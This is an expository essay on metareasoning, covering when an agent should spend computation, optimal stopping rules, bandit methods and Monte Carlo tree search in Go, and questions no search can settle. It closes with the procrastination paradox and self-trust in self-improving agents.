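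Once an agent has dynamic probabilities, it can treat a calculation exactly like an experiment. Icard illustrates this with a scientist who has to tell the local authorities whether to expect icy roads. Predicting ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if wrong, and predicting no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if wrong. The scientist considers ice and no ice equally likely, so predicting ice is the best immediate report, with an expected value of −2.5. A full calculation from the scientist's model would give an answer that is 90 per cent reliable, but it has only a 0.4 chance of finishing, and attempting it lowers the payoff by 2.5. With that deduction included, attempting the calculation has an expected value of −0.4, so the scientist should try it.

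Whether the calculation finishes is a fact about a program, so the 0.4 is a dynamic probability, like the 0.01 in the bet on S. Icard stipulates it. In practice, according to Icard, designers of AI systems usually sort computations into types by easily detected features and estimate the value of each type from past results, as Russell and Wefald did for Othello. These estimates often violate Skyrms's condition for trustworthy thinking, that an agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. Some don't form a proper probability distribution. They can still improve a program's play, and Icard suggests that a limited agent may do better with a simple, slightly incoherent model of its own thinking than with an accurate one that takes too long to use.

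The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and two colleagues object that dynamic probabilities are unprincipled. They argue that an agent should base its beliefs on all its evidence, and that an agent using dynamic probabilities ignores part of what its evidence implies until it has worked that part out. They prefer to measure how incoherent an agent's credences are, and they show how numerical calculations can reduce this incoherence, or at least not increase it. This is a stricter account of what it means to improve one's mathematical beliefs, but it doesn't cover when an improvement is worth the computation it takes, which Savage's bettor needs to know.

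### Thinking as sampling

In Icard's own proposal, the agent has a model of the world that it can run, rather than a stored table of probabilities. Each run produces one possible outcome, as when a person imagines how a journey might go. The agent thinks by running the model repeatedly, and its credence in an outcome is the share of runs that produce it.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two highways and gets a prize of 1 if it picks the faster one. Its model of traffic, weather and roadworks would make the northern highway faster in 70 per cent of runs, but the agent doesn't know that figure. If it runs the model once and follows the result, it picks the northern highway 70 per cent of the time. By the model's own standard, its chance of winning the prize is then

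0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If the agent runs the model three times and goes with the majority, it picks the northern highway about 78 per cent of the time, and its chance of winning rises to 0.61. The two extra runs add about 0.034 to that chance, so the agent should do them only if together they cost less than that. With unlimited runs, its chance of winning would reach 0.7.

On this view, Savage's puzzle about the digit of π hardly comes up, because the agent has no beliefs about the consequences of its knowledge until it does something to produce those beliefs. A credence of 0.7 also gets a physical meaning, namely that a certain process in the agent comes out one way 70 per cent of the time.

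But sampling can only reveal what is already in the model. If the agent's hunches about S come out true in half of its runs, a million runs will bring its estimate very close to 0.5 but never to 1, even if S has a short proof, because imagining that S is true does not prove it. Icard accepts this limit and claims no serious progress on explicit mathematical reasoning. There is also a practical difficulty, because the agent needed the figure of 70 per cent to work out that the two extra runs were worth 0.034, and it was running the model to find that figure.

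An agent could use sampling indirectly for the bet on S by recalling similar conjectures and counting how many were settled with a similar amount of work. This would give it a starting estimate of the chance per step, but the estimate would be reliable only to the extent that those conjectures resemble S.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, build the cost of thinking into the decision itself. Their agent doesn't choose an action directly. It chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine then picks the action. The expected utility of a machine M is

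EU(M) = the sum, over all states s, of Pr(s) × u(s, M's output in s, M's cost in s).

In Halpern and Pass's model, a program's complexity can be its running time, its memory use, its size or even the difficulty of thinking of it. A state describes the outside world and specifies what each program would output and how long it would run. An agent that doesn't know whether a program will finish in time gives some probability to states in which it does and some to states in which it doesn't. At most one of these possibilities is consistent with mathematics, so the model requires impossible states, as Hacking's approach does.

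In one of their examples, the agent is given a number below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) and asked whether it is prime. A correct answer is worth 10, "pass" is worth 1, and a wrong answer loses money. The agent has time for about a million steps. It is sure that some program always gives the right answer within that limit, but doesn't know which one. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the agent can't expect much more than 1 on its own, so learning which program to use is worth almost 9. If the number was picked at random from the whole range, the same information is worth very little, because only about 1 number in 27 is prime and a program that always answers "not prime" will do nearly as well.

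Halpern and Pass call this quantity the value of computational information. It is the difference between what the agent expects if it learns some fact q before choosing a program and what it expects if it has to choose now:

average over q of [best EU(M) given q] − best EU(M) now.

Putting probabilities on calculations not yet done lets an agent value information that the ordinary value of information misses. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits tell the agent nothing about the secret number, so the ordinary calculation values them at zero. But if the agent has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, its chance of opening the safe without help is roughly one in a million, for an expected gain of about $1. If it knows the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is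 certain to succeed, so the digits are worth almost the full $1,000,000.

Information of this kind can also be valuable in the bet on S. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the agent's search method suits S, in which case each step has a 0.1 chance of settling it, and that otherwise the method is useless. The first step still has a 0.01 chance of success overall and is worth 0.001. Now suppose the agent could learn in advance whether the method suits S. If it does, one step is worth 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.019. If it doesn't, the agent takes B immediately. An agent that can take only one step then gains 0.0019 on average, so the information is worth 0.0009 to it, even though its credence in S stays at 0.5.

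The framework shows where each kind of uncertainty enters the decision, but the agent still has to provide the probabilities. Halpern and Pass assume that it can assign a probability to a claim such as "this program will halt within 10,000 steps", and they acknowledge that working out this probability takes computation too. They also point out a complication when the agent knows the question before it chooses a program. For any single number, a program that only prints "prime" or one that only prints "not prime" will give the right answer immediately. Likewise, either "print true" or "print false" is correct for S and takes almost no computation to run, so the only difficulty is knowing which one to trust.

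### How far the decision depends on the number

All of these approaches let the agent use a figure like 0.01, and none of them gives it good reason to choose 0.01 over 0.004. Formal methods for generating credences about mathematics do exist, among them the algorithm in *Logical Induction*, but their guarantees concern the long run and don't fix the value of the next step. In the bet on S, the difference decides what the agent does. With a 0.004 chance of settling S, the first step is worth

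0.004 × 0.2 − 0.001 = −0.0002,

so a myopic agent takes B without computing at all. At 0.01 the step was worth +0.001. The break-even point is 0.005, and an agent would need unusually good self-knowledge to be sure which side of it a proof search falls on.

Experience is of limited help in estimating such small probabilities. Suppose the agent has taken 100 similar steps on similar problems and none settled anything. That would happen about 37 per cent of the time if each step's true chance of settling something were 0.01, and about 67 per cent of the time if it were 0.004. This evidence slightly favours the lower figure, but is too weak to settle the decision. The agent would need about a thousand comparable steps to distinguish the two reliably, and comparable steps are rare in mathematics.

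The agent can also decide wrongly when it has the right total probability of a proof or refutation, because only a proof would change its action. The example assumed that the two were equally likely. If the 0.01 instead splits into a 0.002 chance of a proof and a 0.008 chance of a refutation, the step's expected benefit is 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008, which is less than its cost.

Some decisions are less sensitive to the estimate. The scientist with the icy roads should attempt the full calculation as long as its chance of finishing is above about 22 per cent, so an estimate of 40 per cent leaves some room for error. The precise figure matters most when success is unlikely and each step uses few resources, as in most long searches for proofs, because a small absolute error in the probability can then reverse the decision.

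### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a rare case where such probabilities can be compared with the outcome. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof written in the programming language Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day.

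Few people had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled so soon. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that only days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. A month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz thinks it slightly unfair to treat these as up-to-date predictions, since many forecasters don't keep revising their numbers, but doubts that fresher forecasts would have come anywhere near 2026.

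Claude did worse when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05 per cent and described any figure above 0.5 per cent as badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus forecast gave an even chance of a proof within about nine years. If we assume, as a simplification, that the chance was the same in every 40-day period, that forecast implies about 0.8 per cent per period, roughly 17 times Claude's figure. At Claude's rate, it would have taken about 150 years to reach an even chance.

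A single surprise can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because things with a probability of 0.8 per cent do sometimes happen. People also took a special interest in these forecasts because the event was so surprising, and ignored the many correct forecasts of no breakthrough. Still, the proof is 17 times as likely on the rate implied by Metaculus as on Claude's, so it counts fairly strongly against Claude's estimate. Claude's confidence that nobody could reasonably go above 0.5 per cent is harder to defend than the estimate itself.

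When Claude reviewed its mistake, the largest error it found was not treating the question as evidence. People rarely ask about a proof within 40 days unless they have reason to think one exists or is close. An agent working alone on S gets no such hint, so this part of the failure doesn't apply to the bet.

The assumption of a constant chance is a bigger problem. According to Alpöge's timeline, the advances that led to the proof took 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. The chance that a week's work would settle the hypothesis was presumably tiny for most of its history, then rose very quickly once the right ideas were available. An agent that estimates its chance per step from a long record of failure will miss a change like this and may stop just as the search becomes worthwhile.

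Forecasters can also overreact to such a change. In the week after the announcement, the price on a betting market for settling the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from about 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The problem asks whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he also thought the old price had been too low. The traders had gained only indirect evidence about P versus NP, because the news was that the Riemann hypothesis had been settled sooner than expected. That might mean that AI systems had become much better at finding proofs, or only that the Riemann hypothesis had been easier than it looked. An agent that has just settled one statement faces the same ambiguity when it decides how much work to put into the next.

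## Choosing a stopping rule

Suppose the agent trusts its estimate that each step on S has a 0.01 chance of settling the question, so the first step is worth taking despite the 0.001 penalty. If that step fails, the agent faces the same choice again, perhaps hundreds of times. It needs a stopping rule that covers every position the search could lead to.

Hay and colleagues describe this as a metalevel Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequence of decisions. At each stage the agent is in some state and picks an action, and these two things determine its immediate reward and the chance of each possible next state. In the metalevel version:

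- The state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far.
- The actions are the available computations, plus stopping.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is the price of computation, and adds one result to the list.
- Stopping ends the process and pays the expected utility of the best action in the world, given the results so far.

If U(s) is the payoff from stopping in state s, the value of being in that state is

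V(s) = the larger of U(s) and −c + E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the state after the best available computation and E[V(s′)] is its average value over the possible results. Unlike the myopic formula, this counts everything the agent might do after the next step.

Solving such equations is generally as hard as solving the original search problem, according to *Search as Computation Allocation*. The bet on S is an easy case, because a failed step leaves the agent exactly where it was, with a credence of 0.5 and a 0.01 chance of success on the next step. Once S is settled, the agent gets 0.8 on average, so if it keeps going, its position is worth

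V = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × V − 0.001,

which gives V = 0.7. This is better than taking B for 0.6, so the agent should work on S until it has an answer. The myopic rule also recommends the first step, but it values that step at only 0.001, while the search as a whole is worth 0.1. Both figures assume that the search would settle S eventually, which an agent often can't know.

*Search as Computation Allocation* also applies this framework to an agent with a fixed budget and to one that may stop only when it has proved that its choice is the best. In the bet, the second agent would never take B without refuting S, however much computation that took.

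### How long the optimal rule computes

Hay and colleagues give a simple limit on the expected number of computations under the optimal rule:

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / c.

The agent can always stop immediately, so the optimal rule must do at least as well as that. Its final choice can't be better, on average, than the one it would make knowing the truth. The utility it gives up by computing is therefore, on average, at most the difference in expected utility between choosing with the truth known and choosing immediately, which is the value of perfect information.

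For the bet on S, the limit is 0.2/0.001 = 200 steps. The search takes 100 steps on average, because each step has a 1 in 100 chance of success. If the chance were 1 in 200, the search would take 200 steps on average and use up the entire gain.

This limit applies only to the average. About 13 per cent of searches last more than 200 steps, and in those the agent uses more computation than the answer is worth to it. It should still take step 201, because it can't recover the computation it has already used and its prospects are the same as they were at the start.

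In another example from Hay and colleagues, the actual number of steps has no limit. One action is worth 1/2. Another is equally likely to be worth 1/3 or 2/3, and each computation is a simulation that succeeds with probability equal to that action's true value. Every success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and every failure halves them, so the agent only needs to track successes minus failures. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.005, the best rule is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. If successes are ahead, the agent takes the second action, which it now values at 0.6. Otherwise it takes the first.

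This takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever the score is level, the next two simulations have a 4/9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which leaves the score level again. (The paper gives 1/3, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) The chance that the agent is still undecided is (4/9)⁵, or about 1.7 per cent, after 10 simulations and about 0.03 per cent after 20. It never falls to zero.

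This is what Hay and colleagues mean when they write in their introduction that an optimal policy can "compute forever". An endless run of level scores is possible, but its probability is zero. Their theorem shows that the optimal rule stops with probability one, because any rule with a positive probability of never stopping would have an infinite expected cost.

That argument depends on each further computation reducing utility by an amount that doesn't shrink towards zero. If computation doesn't reduce utility, the argument doesn't rule out the endless postponement that Skyrms described.

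### When the myopic rule gives the right answer

The optimal rule is usually too hard to calculate, but the myopic rule is easy, and Hay and colleagues prove two theorems about when an agent can rely on it.

If the myopic rule continues computing, the optimal rule does too. The myopic rule continues only when computing for one more step and then acting is better than acting now. An agent following the optimal rule could also do this, so stopping can't be its best option.

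Stopping when the myopic rule recommends it isn't always right, but it is certainly right if the rule would also recommend stopping in every state the agent could reach by computing further. In any plan with a limited number of steps, the last step then has no expected net benefit, so the agent would do at least as well without it. The same is true of the step before, and so on back to the first. Plans with no such limit don't help either, because any plan worth following has a finite expected length, and cutting it off very late makes almost no difference to its value.

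The second theorem can put a firm limit on the number of computations. Suppose one action has a known value λ between 0 and 1, and another pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. At the start, the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each computation simulates the uncertain action once. After n simulations, the expected benefit of one more is at most

λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3),

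because each new result has less effect on an average that already includes many others. Once this falls to c or below, the myopic rule stops. It would also stop in every later state, since n can only grow, so the optimal rule stops too. The quantity λ(1 − λ) is never more than 1/4, so the agent performs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. If c is 0.01, that is 22.

The earlier example had no such limit because the agent considered only two success rates possible. When it had seen equal numbers of successes and failures, the next result changed its beliefs as much after a hundred simulations as at the start.

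### Why the myopic rule stops too early

The myopic rule can miss a gain that takes more than one step, as in the example with steps of 0.08. A similar change to the bet on S shows how much the agent can lose this way. Suppose each step moves the agent's credence in S up or down by 0.05, with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 1. The first step from 0.5 can lead only to 0.55 or 0.45. Neither would change the agent's choice, so under the myopic rule it takes B for 0.6.

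Two steps don't help either, because they can raise the credence to 0.6 at most, where A and B are equally good. Three upward steps, which have a 1 in 8 chance, would raise it to 0.65 and improve the agent's payoff by 0.05. A three-step plan therefore has an expected benefit of about 0.006, before subtracting 0.003 for the computation.

The best rule here is to continue until the credence reaches 0 or 1. Each end is ten steps from 0.5, and a credence that moves at random takes 10 × 10 = 100 steps on average to reach one of them. These steps lower the expected value by 0.1, to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the same as in the original bet. The myopic agent loses 0.1 by stopping immediately.

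At a credence of 0.6, an agent following the myopic rule would take another step, because a single upward move would make A the better choice. The agent can reach 0.6 from 0.5, so the theorem that would justify stopping doesn't apply.

Choosing when to stop is difficult because the benefit of computing can grow along the way. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) observes that stopping at the first step whose gain is smaller than its penalty is optimal when gains never increase from one step to the next. If gains can increase, a later gain can justify taking an unhelpful step first. In the modified bet, the first two steps add nothing and the third adds 0.006.

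Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, describe an odd consequence of the same pattern. Suppose an agent must choose among many options that look alike, using a limited number of measurements. It often does better to ignore some options completely than to measure them all equally, because it may learn too little from a few measurements of each.

### The blinkered rule

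Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered rule. For each action, the agent works out how much it could gain by studying that action alone, for as many steps as are worthwhile, while its estimates of the other actions stay fixed. It continues computing if the benefit of at least one of these plans outweighs the computation it requires. Like Russell and Wefald's simplified formula, this rule works only when each computation affects the estimate of one action.

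The blinkered rule's estimate of a computation's value is at least as high as the myopic rule's and no higher than the true value. It is also fairly easy to calculate, because a choice among 25 actions splits into 25 small problems, each comparing one uncertain action with a fixed alternative. In the bet on S, only A is uncertain, so the blinkered rule is optimal in both versions.

A blinkered agent can still stop too early if it needs to learn about two actions. Suppose the first action is worth 0.5 or 0.7 and the second is worth 0.35 or 0.55, independently and with equal probability. The agent prefers the first because its expected value is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for the second. Learning that the first is worth only 0.5 wouldn't change this choice, because 0.5 is still more than 0.45. Learning that the second is worth 0.55 wouldn't change it either, because 0.55 is still less than 0.6.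 Neither computation is worth anything alone, so the agent stops. But there is a 1 in 4 chance that both results occur, in which case the agent would gain 0.05 by switching. The expected gain from investigating both actions is therefore 0.0125, well above the 0.002 lost if each computation reduces utility by 0.001.

Hay and colleagues tested the blinkered rule on simulated problems with 25 actions, each with its own unknown chance of success. They used a wide range of penalties per simulation and scored each method by how far its final choice fell short of the best one, plus the total penalty for its simulations. The blinkered rule did significantly better than all the other methods over 1,000 trials. The myopic rule stopped improving at low penalties because it soon reached a position where no single simulation could change its choice, and lowering the penalty further didn't help.

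### Choosing what to compute next

An agent with several things to think about also has to decide where to start. Hay and colleagues show that giving each computation a score based only on the action it concerns, and always doing the one with the highest score, can't work in general.

In their example, the first action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in both cases. A third action has a known value. The agent can find out the exact value of the first or second action at a price of 0.2 each. These are its expected payoffs if it makes the best use of whatever it learns:

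| Value of the third action | Act now | Examine the first action first | Examine the second action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Changing the third action's value changes which computation is best, even though the first two actions stay the same. When the third action is worth 0, the second is the agent's best fallback, so the agent should examine the first action and, if the result is bad, take the second without examining it. When the third action is worth 1, it is a safe fallback, so the agent can start by checking whether the second action is worth 1.75.

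Economists study a similar problem called Pandora's box, in which an agent pays for each box it opens and keeps the best prize it finds. Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that if the agent must open a box before taking it, a simple score for each box gives the optimal order for opening them. But Fu, Li and Liu (2022) prove in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that if the agent may also take a box unopened, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large numbers of boxes. They also give a method that gets as close to the best payoff as desired in a reasonable time. Most thinking before acting resembles the harder version, because an agent can always take action A without having proved S.

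Hay and colleagues show that computing is worthwhile only when the value of the known alternative lies within a certain interval, which may be empty. In the original bet on S, the interval for B's payoff runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent should immediately take A if the payoff is below 0.2 and B if it is above 0.8.

### Thinking is not a bandit problem

Many programs choose their computations with methods designed for a different task, the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. A popular method, UCB1, gives each machine the score

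average payout so far + C√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of pulls on that machine, N is the total number of pulls and C is a constant. The gambler always plays the machine with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for machines that the gambler has rarely tried.

In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári adapted UCB1 to game playing. Their method, UCT, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by simulating many ways the game could continue. UCT treats each possible move as a slot machine and each simulated win as a payout, and applies the UCB1 score at every position in the search tree. UCT became the core of a successful Go program.

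A simulated loss uses only computing time, usually the same amount whichever move the program simulates. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, explains that UCT is designed to get good results in the simulations themselves, although only the quality of the move it finally plays matters. It therefore avoids simulating moves that look bad, even when simulating them would help it choose. Hay and colleagues also point out that bandit methods assume an endless series of pulls, so they include no rule for when to stop.

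When Hay and colleagues gave UCB1 a good stopping rule in problems with 25 actions, it still made poor choices about what to simulate. In a second experiment, they gave every method the same fixed number of simulations, from 200 upwards, so that none had to decide when to stop. UCB1 always did considerably worse than methods based on the value of information.

*Search as Computation Allocation* shows how to get from the full value of a computation to UCT in three approximations. The first is the myopic one. The second counts only a simulation's effect on the choice at each position in the tree, whether or not it would change the program's actual move. The third replaces the expected improvement in that choice with an optimistic estimate of each move's value. The resulting rule is quick to calculate, but it leaves out how much the program would gain by switching moves.

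A real gambler can also plan ahead before each pull. In *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, Godara and Alemán (2024) model an agent that loses some reward for each step of planning and learns about the machines only by playing them. They prove that an ideal planner plans only when it will then choose a different machine than it would have without planning. In their model, each planning step adds a known piece to the agent's map of possible futures, so the ideal policy can account for the step's effect in advance. An agent working on S can't do this, and even the best search often ends with the agent choosing B, as it would have without searching.

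### The Go experiment

Hay and colleagues also tested their approach in Go. They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to use the value of information when choosing which possible next move to simulate. Deeper in the tree, Pachi still used UCT because they had no better proposal for those positions.

The program has no ready-made probabilities for how good a move is, so it calculates an upper limit on the value of another simulation. For a move other than the current favourite, one version of this limit is

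(2(1 − a)/n) × e^(−1.37 (a − b)² n),

where a is the favourite's average result, b is the other move's average and n is the number of times the program has simulated the other move. If the favourite wins 60 per cent of its simulations and the other move wins 50 per cent, the limit after 500 simulations of the other move is about 1.7 in a million. After 600 it is about 0.35 in a million. The program stops when the limits for all the moves, including the favourite, are below a chosen price.

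If the agent saves a simulation, it can use it on a later move, so by running one now it gives up what that simulation could have contributed later in the game. Hay and colleagues didn't know how much this was and found by experiment that a value of about one in a million was suitable.

They played the modified program against the original UCT version on a 9 × 9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting. At 10,000 simulations per move, the modified version won 64 per cent of its games. That is much too large a difference to be due to chance, though they chose the penalty for computing by trying several values and keeping the one that won most often. They also used a simpler version of Pachi, not its strongest, to keep other features from obscuring the result.

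Early stopping helped most when the program had a moderate number of simulations. With too few, it stopped before finding a good move, and with very many, it gained little by saving some for later.

Later programs have also benefited from stopping early. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) found that two minutes of search didn't change a neural network's initial move in more than half of the positions they examined in full-size Go and the related game NoGo. They trained a program to predict when it could stop searching. In NoGo, it ran 2.5 times as fast as the original program with a similar winning rate. When both used the same number of simulations on average, it won 61 per cent of the games between them.

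AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, also kept the bandit approach to choosing simulations. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out that AlphaZero's rule for its next move was designed to maximise the total reward over many trials, and replaces it with one designed to improve the final choice. With this and other changes, the program did significantly better when it could run only a few simulations, and matched the best existing programs in Go, chess and Atari games.

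### Planning several moves ahead

The method in the Go experiment treats the value of each possible next move as fixed. But as Sezener notes, a move's value depends on how well the program will play afterwards, which depends on how much more computing it will do.

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. A person chooses a room and then takes one box from it. Each box is equally likely to contain $1 or nothing. If the person must pick a box blindly, both rooms are worth 50 cents. If they can look inside all the boxes after entering, the first room is worth 75 cents and the second about 97. The second room is better only because of what the person will learn after choosing it.

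Sezener and Dayan calculate two values for each move. The static value assumes the agent will do no more thinking before its later moves, and the dynamic value assumes the agent will resolve all its uncertainty before making them. With any realistic amount of future thinking, the true value is between the two.

Sezener and Dayan also count a benefit that the usual formula leaves out. That formula gives a computation no value if it leaves the next move unchanged, but the computation may reveal a better move to play afterwards, which makes the planned next move more valuable. Counting this improvement makes their programs less likely to stop too early. It doesn't help the myopic agent in the modified bet on S, because the bet involves only one choice and the two formulas therefore give the same answer.

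Sezener and Dayan tested the method on peg solitaire, using a 4 × 4 board with nine pegs. The version based on static values left the fewest pegs when the program could run only a few simulations. With many simulations, the version based on dynamic values tied for the best result. This is roughly as expected, since the static calculation assumes no further thinking and the dynamic one assumes plenty. Both versions require considerable computation, however, and they caution that the method may be worth using only when the simulations themselves are computationally demanding.

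## Goals that no finite amount of thought may settle

In the original bet on S, every step had a 1 in 100 chance of success no matter how many had already failed, so the agent was sure to get an answer eventually. An agent working on an open mathematical problem can't be sure of that. How long it should keep trying depends on what its search could ever find.

### What a search can find

A long enough computation is sure to answer some questions, such as the value of Savage's digit of π or the result of perfect play in chess. The agent knows this, even though it may not have time to finish the computation.

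For other questions, a search can confirm only one of the two possible answers. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks the even numbers in order will find a counterexample if one exists. If none exists, the program runs forever without confirming the conjecture. The goal of having a program that never prints an error message has the same structure.

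Some questions will never be answered either way by a search. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a refutation. The best-known example from set theory is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. An agent could check every proof from the standard axioms without finding one that settles it.

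Whether an agent can settle a question depends on its method of search as well as on the question. Checking even numbers can only refute Goldbach's conjecture, but a search through proofs might establish it. A question is settleable for an agent if the agent's search would eventually answer it.

If the agent knows that S isn't settleable, it should take B without searching. Learning the truth would still be worth 0.2, but no step can provide any of that value, so each step is worth −c. Usually the agent doesn't know whether S is settleable, and no general method can determine this. The search is then worth starting because S might be settleable, but the agent should give up at some point because it might not be.

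### When to give up on S

Suppose S is settleable with probability 0.5. Each step has a 0.02 chance of settling S if it is settleable, with a proof and a refutation equally likely, and no chance otherwise. The agent also thinks an unsettleable S is as likely to be true as false, so a failed step leaves its credence in S at 0.5.

The first step succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, exactly as in the original bet. But each failure is now evidence that S isn't settleable. After n failures, the probability that it is settleable has fallen to

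q = 0.98ⁿ / (1 + 0.98ⁿ).

This is 45 per cent after 10 failures and about 25 per cent after 55. Since settling S is worth 0.2 on average, the next step has an expected benefit of

q × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004q.

With c = 0.001, the step is worth taking as long as q is above 0.25. This stops being true after 55 failures, so the agent then gives up and takes B. With c = 0.0005, it continues until q falls below 0.125, which happens after 97 failures.

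This is the myopic rule. It is optimal here because it meets Hay and colleagues' condition that an agent that stops under the rule would also stop in every state it could reach by computing further. After 55 failures, another step either settles S, which leaves nothing to compute, or fails, which lowers q again, so no later step can be worth more than the one the agent has just rejected.

| Price of a step | Failures before giving up | Chance of settling S first | Value of the bet |
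|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55 | 34% | 0.623 |
| 0.0005 | 97 | 43% | 0.651 |
| 0.0001 | 182 | 49% | 0.686 |
| 0.00001 | 297 | 50% | 0.698 |

Doubt about whether S is settleable takes away most of the benefit of searching. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the original bet was worth 0.7 and this one is worth 0.623, even though the first step looks the same in both. The agent gives up when the expected benefit of the next step no longer justifies the penalty, even though it still thinks there is nearly a 1 in 4 chance that S is settleable.

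Cheaper computing has surprisingly little effect on how long the agent persists. The exact condition for taking another step is

n < ln((0.004 − c)/c) / 0.0202,

where 0.0202 is −ln 0.98. When c is small, the limit grows with the logarithm of 1/c, so making computation ten times cheaper adds only about 114 steps. At a price of one billionth per step, the agent would still stop after 753 failures. A settleable S would almost certainly have given way by then.

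This result depends on the agent knowing the 0.02 figure. Suppose it still thinks S is settleable with probability 0.5 but has no idea how hard the problem is, and considers every chance per step from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n failures, the next step succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2)². The agent then gives up after 13 failures if the price c is 0.001, and after 140 if c is 0.00001. The number of failures it tolerates now grows with the square root of 1/c, so reducing c a hundredfold makes the search about ten times as long, because a long run of failures may only mean that S is difficult. This case is more realistic for most famous open problems, and a lower c gives an agent much more reason to persist with them.

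### When finding nothing is evidence

Failure to settle a one-way question is evidence about the answer, unlike failure in the give-up calculation. Let S now be the claim that a certain program will never print an error message. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in S, and thinks that if S is false, each step of running the program has a 0.02 chance of producing the message. After n steps without one, the agent's credence in S is 1/(1 + 0.98ⁿ), which rises towards 1 without reaching it.

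The agent begins by preferring B. After 21 clean steps its credence in S passes 0.6 and it prefers A. It keeps running the program because an error message would let it switch back to B and get 0.6 instead of nothing. If c is 0.001, continuing is worthwhile until its credence reaches about 0.92, after 119 clean steps. It then stops and takes A. On average it gets 0.69, net of the c deducted for each step.

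An agent following the myopic rule would never have started computing. One step without an error raises its credence only to 0.505, and an error would confirm its preference for B, so no single step could change its choice.

An agent that cares about an endless future can therefore act sensibly without settling the question, but it relies on an assumption about how soon faults tend to appear. If the program has a fault that shows up only after a billion steps, the agent learns nothing about it from the first 119.

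### When thinking costs nothing

Now return to the version where S may be unsettleable, and set c to zero. If the agent plans to stop after n failures and take B, its expected payoff is

0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

The expected payoff is 0.687 for a plan of 100 steps and 0.698 for 200. It keeps rising towards 0.7 without reaching it, so a longer plan is always better. But an agent that never gives up does much worse. Half the time S is settleable and the agent gets 0.8 on average. The other half it searches forever and gets nothing, so its expected payoff is only 0.4, which is less than it would get by taking B at the start without thinking.

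An agent following the myopic rule ends up in the endless postponement that Skyrms described, because after every failure one more free step looks slightly better than acting now. No optimal rule can replace it, because no plan is best.

The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces. Ordinary wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but Pollock imagined a wine that keeps improving forever and asked when one should drink it. Any date is too early because the wine would be better later, but never drinking it is a waste.

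The difficulty is sharper in Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, because the agent gains nothing by waiting. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent that wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button today, tomorrow it will either press it or have found a good argument that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

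Their agent presses the button by default, and does anything else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To prove that waiting is safe, it has to assume that whatever its future self proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that this assumption is disastrous when its future self uses the same axioms. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself, even if the statement is false. A system that can prove that conditional for every statement can therefore prove anything, including that waiting forever is fine.

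Standard set theory doesn't prove its own reliability in this way, so an agent using it can't justify waiting and presses the button. For the same reason, it can't justify replacing itself with an improved version that reasons as it does, even an obviously safe one. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two ways to restore some of this trust. The simpler is a countdown in which each version of the agent uses a weaker system than the one before and trusts only systems weaker than its own. An agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself seven times before it runs out of levels.

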